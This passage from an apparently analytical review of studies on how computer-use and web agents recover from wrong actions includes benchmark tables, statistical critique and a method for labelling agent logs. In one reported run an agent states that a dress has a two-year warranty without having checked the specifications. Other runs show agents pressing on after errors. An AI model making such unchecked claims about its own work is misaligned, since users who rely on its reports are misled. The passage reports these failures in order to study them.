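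The paper's claim that success rose more than tenfold also can't be true of the average agent if the appendix rates are typical. A gain of 17.86 points is a tenfold rise only if the starting rate is 2.0% or lower. In the table, the average unprompted rate across the five agents ranges from 5.2% at ten steps to 13.0% at two steps. The claim may be true of particular agents or settings.

Agents with extensive training on computer tasks gained less from the summary than the general models did. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on runs that only move forward may weaken the ability to go back. Neither of the two specially trained agents they tested, EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS, fits this explanation neatly. On OSWorld, UI-TARS restored 27% to 32% of one-step cases with the summary, depending on its settings, compared with 7% to 12% unprompted, which is about as large as the average gain.

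EvoCUA-32B restored at most 4.4% of one-step cases on OSWorld, but 14% to 20% on Windows. It also did better on five-step cases than on one-step cases in every setting tested, with rates from 4.8% to 20.6%. If the agent were generally unable to go back, its results should not vary this much between tests. The mix of tasks may explain part of the variation, since each agent's cases come from its own successes. Presentations made up 38% of EvoCUA's one-step OSWorld cases and none were in the Chrome browser, while a quarter of UI-TARS's cases were in Chrome. A fairer comparison would give both agents the same states.

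### Whether returning helps to finish the task

To test whether going back helps agents complete more tasks, Bang and colleagues added automatic recovery to ordinary OSWorld runs. After each step, another model, Qwen3.6-Plus, judged whether something had gone wrong. If so, Qwen3.6-Plus chose an earlier step to return to, and the agent had up to ten extra steps to restore the state at that point before resuming the task.

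| Agent | Information for the return | Runs | Without recovery | With recovery | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | History up to the target | 3 | 39.4 ± 1.2% | 44.3 ± 1.9% | +4.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Summary | 3 | 39.4 ± 1.2% | 41.1 ± 3.1% | +1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Whole history | 3 | 39.4 ± 1.2% | 40.5 ± 1.0% | +1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No history | 3 | 39.4 ± 1.2% | 40.2 ± 1.8% | +0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 2 | 70.3 ± 0.7% | 71.8 ± 1.5% | +1.5 |
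| Qwen3.5-9B | Summary | 2 | 38.8 ± 0.6% | 41.6 ± 4.1% | +2.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Summary | 2 | 17.3 ± 1.6% | 15.7 ± 0.7% | −1.5 |
| EvoCUA-32B | Summary | 2 | 54.9 ± 4.4% | 51.6 ± 2.5% | −3.3 |

Only the change in the first row is clearly larger than the noise. If the spreads are standard deviations over $n$ runs, as is usual, the standard error of a change is $\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/n}$. For the first row that is 1.3 points, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 9 points. Since this is the best of four versions, the true gain is probably smaller than 4.9 points. In every other row the change is less than 1.5 standard errors, and with two or three runs it would have to be much larger to count as evidence.

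Bang and colleagues conclude that a weak attempt to return can derail a run, partly because UI-TARS and EvoCUA-32B got worse, but both drops could be due to chance. Their other evidence is somewhat better. Allowing more recovery attempts per task helped Qwen3.5-9B and UI-TARS but hurt EvoCUA-32B, and they found runs in which a failed return led directly to a wrong action.

In one of those runs, the agent had to change the font of a document. After the attempted return, a terminal window covered the document, but the agent scrolled as if the list of fonts were still open. The harness may have contributed to this error. After each return, it cuts the agent's history back to the target step and tells the agent that the environment has been recovered, apparently whether or not the return worked. An agent that relies on this message would expect an open font list. A safer design would test the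 restored state first, as the trial replay in WebOperator does, and tell the agent when the return has failed.

### Wrong pages and lookalike items

ReTRACE mostly covers desktop programs, as web tasks make up 13% of OSWorld and 21% of WindowsAgentArena. For websites, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebStep, a benchmark of 1,800 tasks on ten imitation sites, including a shop, an email client and a code-hosting site. Each site has an explicit model of its states. When an agent clicks, the site updates this model and draws the page from it, so the benchmark has an exact record of every page and item the agent opened. Each run can then be written as a readable list, such as "opened repository 20, went back, opened repository 23, starred it".

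Many WebStep tasks include lookalike items, which match the right one in the search results and differ only on their own pages. For instance, a user might want a book with a leather cover when the search results don't show covers. The agent then has to open candidates and go back from the wrong ones. Chung and colleagues measure exploration success, the share of runs in which the last item the agent opened before its first task-completing action was the right one. An agent that opens two wrong items and then the right one passes. The last two columns of the table divide success with lookalikes by success without them.

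| Agent | No lookalikes | One lookalike | Three lookalikes | Kept with one | Kept with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent (GPT-5.4) | 93.4% | 84.3% | 84.2% | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.1% | 73.0% | 53.3% | 84% | 61% |
| Fara-7B | 71.5% | 49.4% | 32.3% | 69% | 45% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 74.8% | 38.2% | 31.9% | 51% | 43% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 68.2% | 44.9% | 35.8% | 66% | 52% |

An agent that picked one candidate at random would keep half of its success with one lookalike and a quarter with three. GUI-Owl kept 51% of its success with one and 43% with three, so with one lookalike it did no better than random picking. GPT-5.4 kept 90% with three. This comparison is approximate because tasks with more lookalikes may also differ in other ways, and an agent can sometimes avoid having to choose among the candidates. In one email task, UI-TARS searched for an unusual word in the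 right message and starred the only result.

Chung and colleagues located wrong turns by comparing failed and successful runs of the same task and finding the last state they shared. When the failed run then took a different path, its first wrong action was most often opening the wrong item's page, which accounted for between 28% (UI-TARS) and 41% (Qwen3.5) of these cases. Wrong searches and wrong filters made up most of the rest. These shares don't show whether the agent came back from the wrong page, because an agent that returned and then failed later would be counted in the same group as one that stayed.

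When agents finished too early, the step that four of the five had most often skipped was opening an item's page. They pressed on with a plausible result without looking for evidence against it. In one run, UI-TARS had to find a dress with a two-year warranty. It put the first likely dress in the basket and wrote that the dress came with the warranty, although it had never scrolled down to the specifications.

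WebStep's closest measure of how often agents go back is its navigation score. Among tasks whose shortest solution includes a navigation action, this is the share in which the agent took at least one. GPT-5.4 scored 79.8%, Qwen3.5 76.2%, UI-TARS 65.2%, Fara 59.8% and GUI-Owl 58.2%. But navigation also includes turning to the next page of results and switching folders, and the score doesn't account for whether the agent had opened a wrong page first.

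The score doesn't track task success either. On the question-and-answer site, where navigation means only going back and turning pages, GPT-5.4 scored 43% and Qwen3.5 73%, but GPT-5.4 completed 78.9% of the tasks and Qwen3.5 52.8%. GPT-5.4 may have visited fewer wrong questions before finding the right one. A later version of *Where Did It Go Wrong?* adds Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a sixth agent, so its figures may differ slightly.

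### Counting back actions

Other studies count how often agents go back, but they don't link those returns to wrong pages. *BrowserForge* (2026), a project that trains small web agents, sorted 100 runs of a 4-billion-parameter agent on live websites by outcome. Of these, 22 fell into a group with three or more back actions, which the researchers describe as aimless behavior. Each run could belong to only one group, so the 22 may leave out runs that went back three or more times but were classified as successful or stuck clicking.

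Some systems build backtracking into the program around the model. TESSARA, which writes and runs scripts for testing websites, backtracked in 218 of 643 WebVoyager tasks (33.9%), according to *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026). Clicks made up 35% of its actions and caused 44% of its backtracking, mostly because they hit the wrong element. Temporary pop-ups and pages scrolled to the wrong place also caused some of the backtracking, so the 33.9% doesn't measure how often the agent reached a wrong page.

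WebOperator had a similar rate, with at least one return in about 40% of the tasks it completed. Dihan and colleagues report that fewer than 3% of tasks needed five or more. BEAP-Agent's rate on desktop tasks was also close, at 35.8%. These similarities mean little because the systems worked on different tasks and used different triggers. All three rates depend on how readily a program triggers a return, so none measures how often a model goes back by itself.

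No study cited here reports the share of wrong pages from which an agent returned without a prompt, which is the number a tester would most want. Anyone could calculate it from WebStep's records, which list the right item for each task and every page the agent opened, but they would have to exclude pages the agent needed to open to compare candidates.

### Labeling a log

Without such records, a tester can label the logs by hand. A run can contain several errors with a different response to each, so the labels should apply to errors and not to whole runs. In this invented log, the user asked for one white lamp, delivered to the office:

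```
 1  search  "desk lamp"
 2  open    "Arc lamp, brass"       wrong color
 3  back
 4  open    "Arc lamp, white"
 5  click   "Add to basket"
 6  click   "Add to basket"         second lamp
 7  open    basket
 8  set     quantity to 1
 9  click   "Checkout"
10  click   "Home, 14 Mill Lane"    wrong address
11  click   "Continue"
12  click   "Standard delivery"
13  click   "Continue"
14  click   "Place order"
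```

The agent backtracked from the brass lamp, since it returned to the search results and chose a different result. It made a forward repair to the basket, since it corrected the quantity with a control it hadn't used before. It pressed on after choosing the wrong address, and the order failed. A single label for the run, such as "recovered" or "did not recover", would leave out two of these three facts.

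For each error, the tester can work through four steps:

1. Write down what the action left wrong. It may be only the page on display, or it may be a saved value such as an address.
2. Follow the log until that thing is right or the run ends.
3. Label the route as backtracking, forward repair or pressing on.
4. Record separately whether the error is gone and whether the agent's reasoning mentions it.

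The fourth step matters because an agent can go back without fixing its mistake. In one WebStep run, Fara had to filter a list of code repositories by the language TypeScript and star the one with the most copies. It clicked a "TypeScript" label next to a repository instead of the filter, and that repository's page opened. It went back, but its reasoning shows it believed the filter was on. It then sorted the unfiltered list and starred the top entry. Counting back actions would classify this run as a recovery, even though the agent pressed on without the filter.

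| Run in WebStep | Route | Error gone? |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the wrong repository, went back, opened the right one | Backtracking | Yes |
| Missed the TypeScript filter, went back from the wrong page, starred the top entry | Pressing on without the filter | No |
| Put a dress in the basket without checking its warranty | Pressing on | No |
| Opened the right sleeping bag, went back to check two lanterns, returned and put the sleeping bag in the basket | None, as there was no error | Not applicable |

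The first run in the table still failed its task because, after starring the right repository, the agent typed the title of a new issue but never submitted it. An agent can therefore get a low score for the whole task even if it went back successfully, or a high score despite errors that happened not to matter.

The number of back actions is a poor measure of recovery. In the last run, UI-TARS went back three times while comparing products and never made a mistake that needed repair. Suppose an agent opens a wrong page in 40 of 100 runs and returns from it in 10 of those. In the other 60 runs it makes no mistake, but in 44 of them it uses the back button to compare products. Then 54% of runs include a back action, although the agent returned from only 25% of its wrong pages.

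Some logs fit none of the three labels. An agent that clicks the same dead button until its steps run out makes no progress on the task, so it isn't pressing on, and its log needs a label such as "stuck". An agent that reaches the step limit soon after an error may have had no chance to respond, so a tester should list its log as undecided. Stopping to report the problem also needs its own label, especially when the agent can't undo the fault.

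Undoing an action directly is another borderline case. In one WebStep run, UI-TARS added a thumbs-up to a chat message when the task called for a different reaction, then removed it. This restored the message to its earlier state, so it counts as backtracking under the definition used here, although the agent never left the page. Another tester might reasonably call it a forward repair, so two people should independently label the same sample of errors. They should report kappa as well as raw agreement, because pressing on may be so common that they would often agree by chance.
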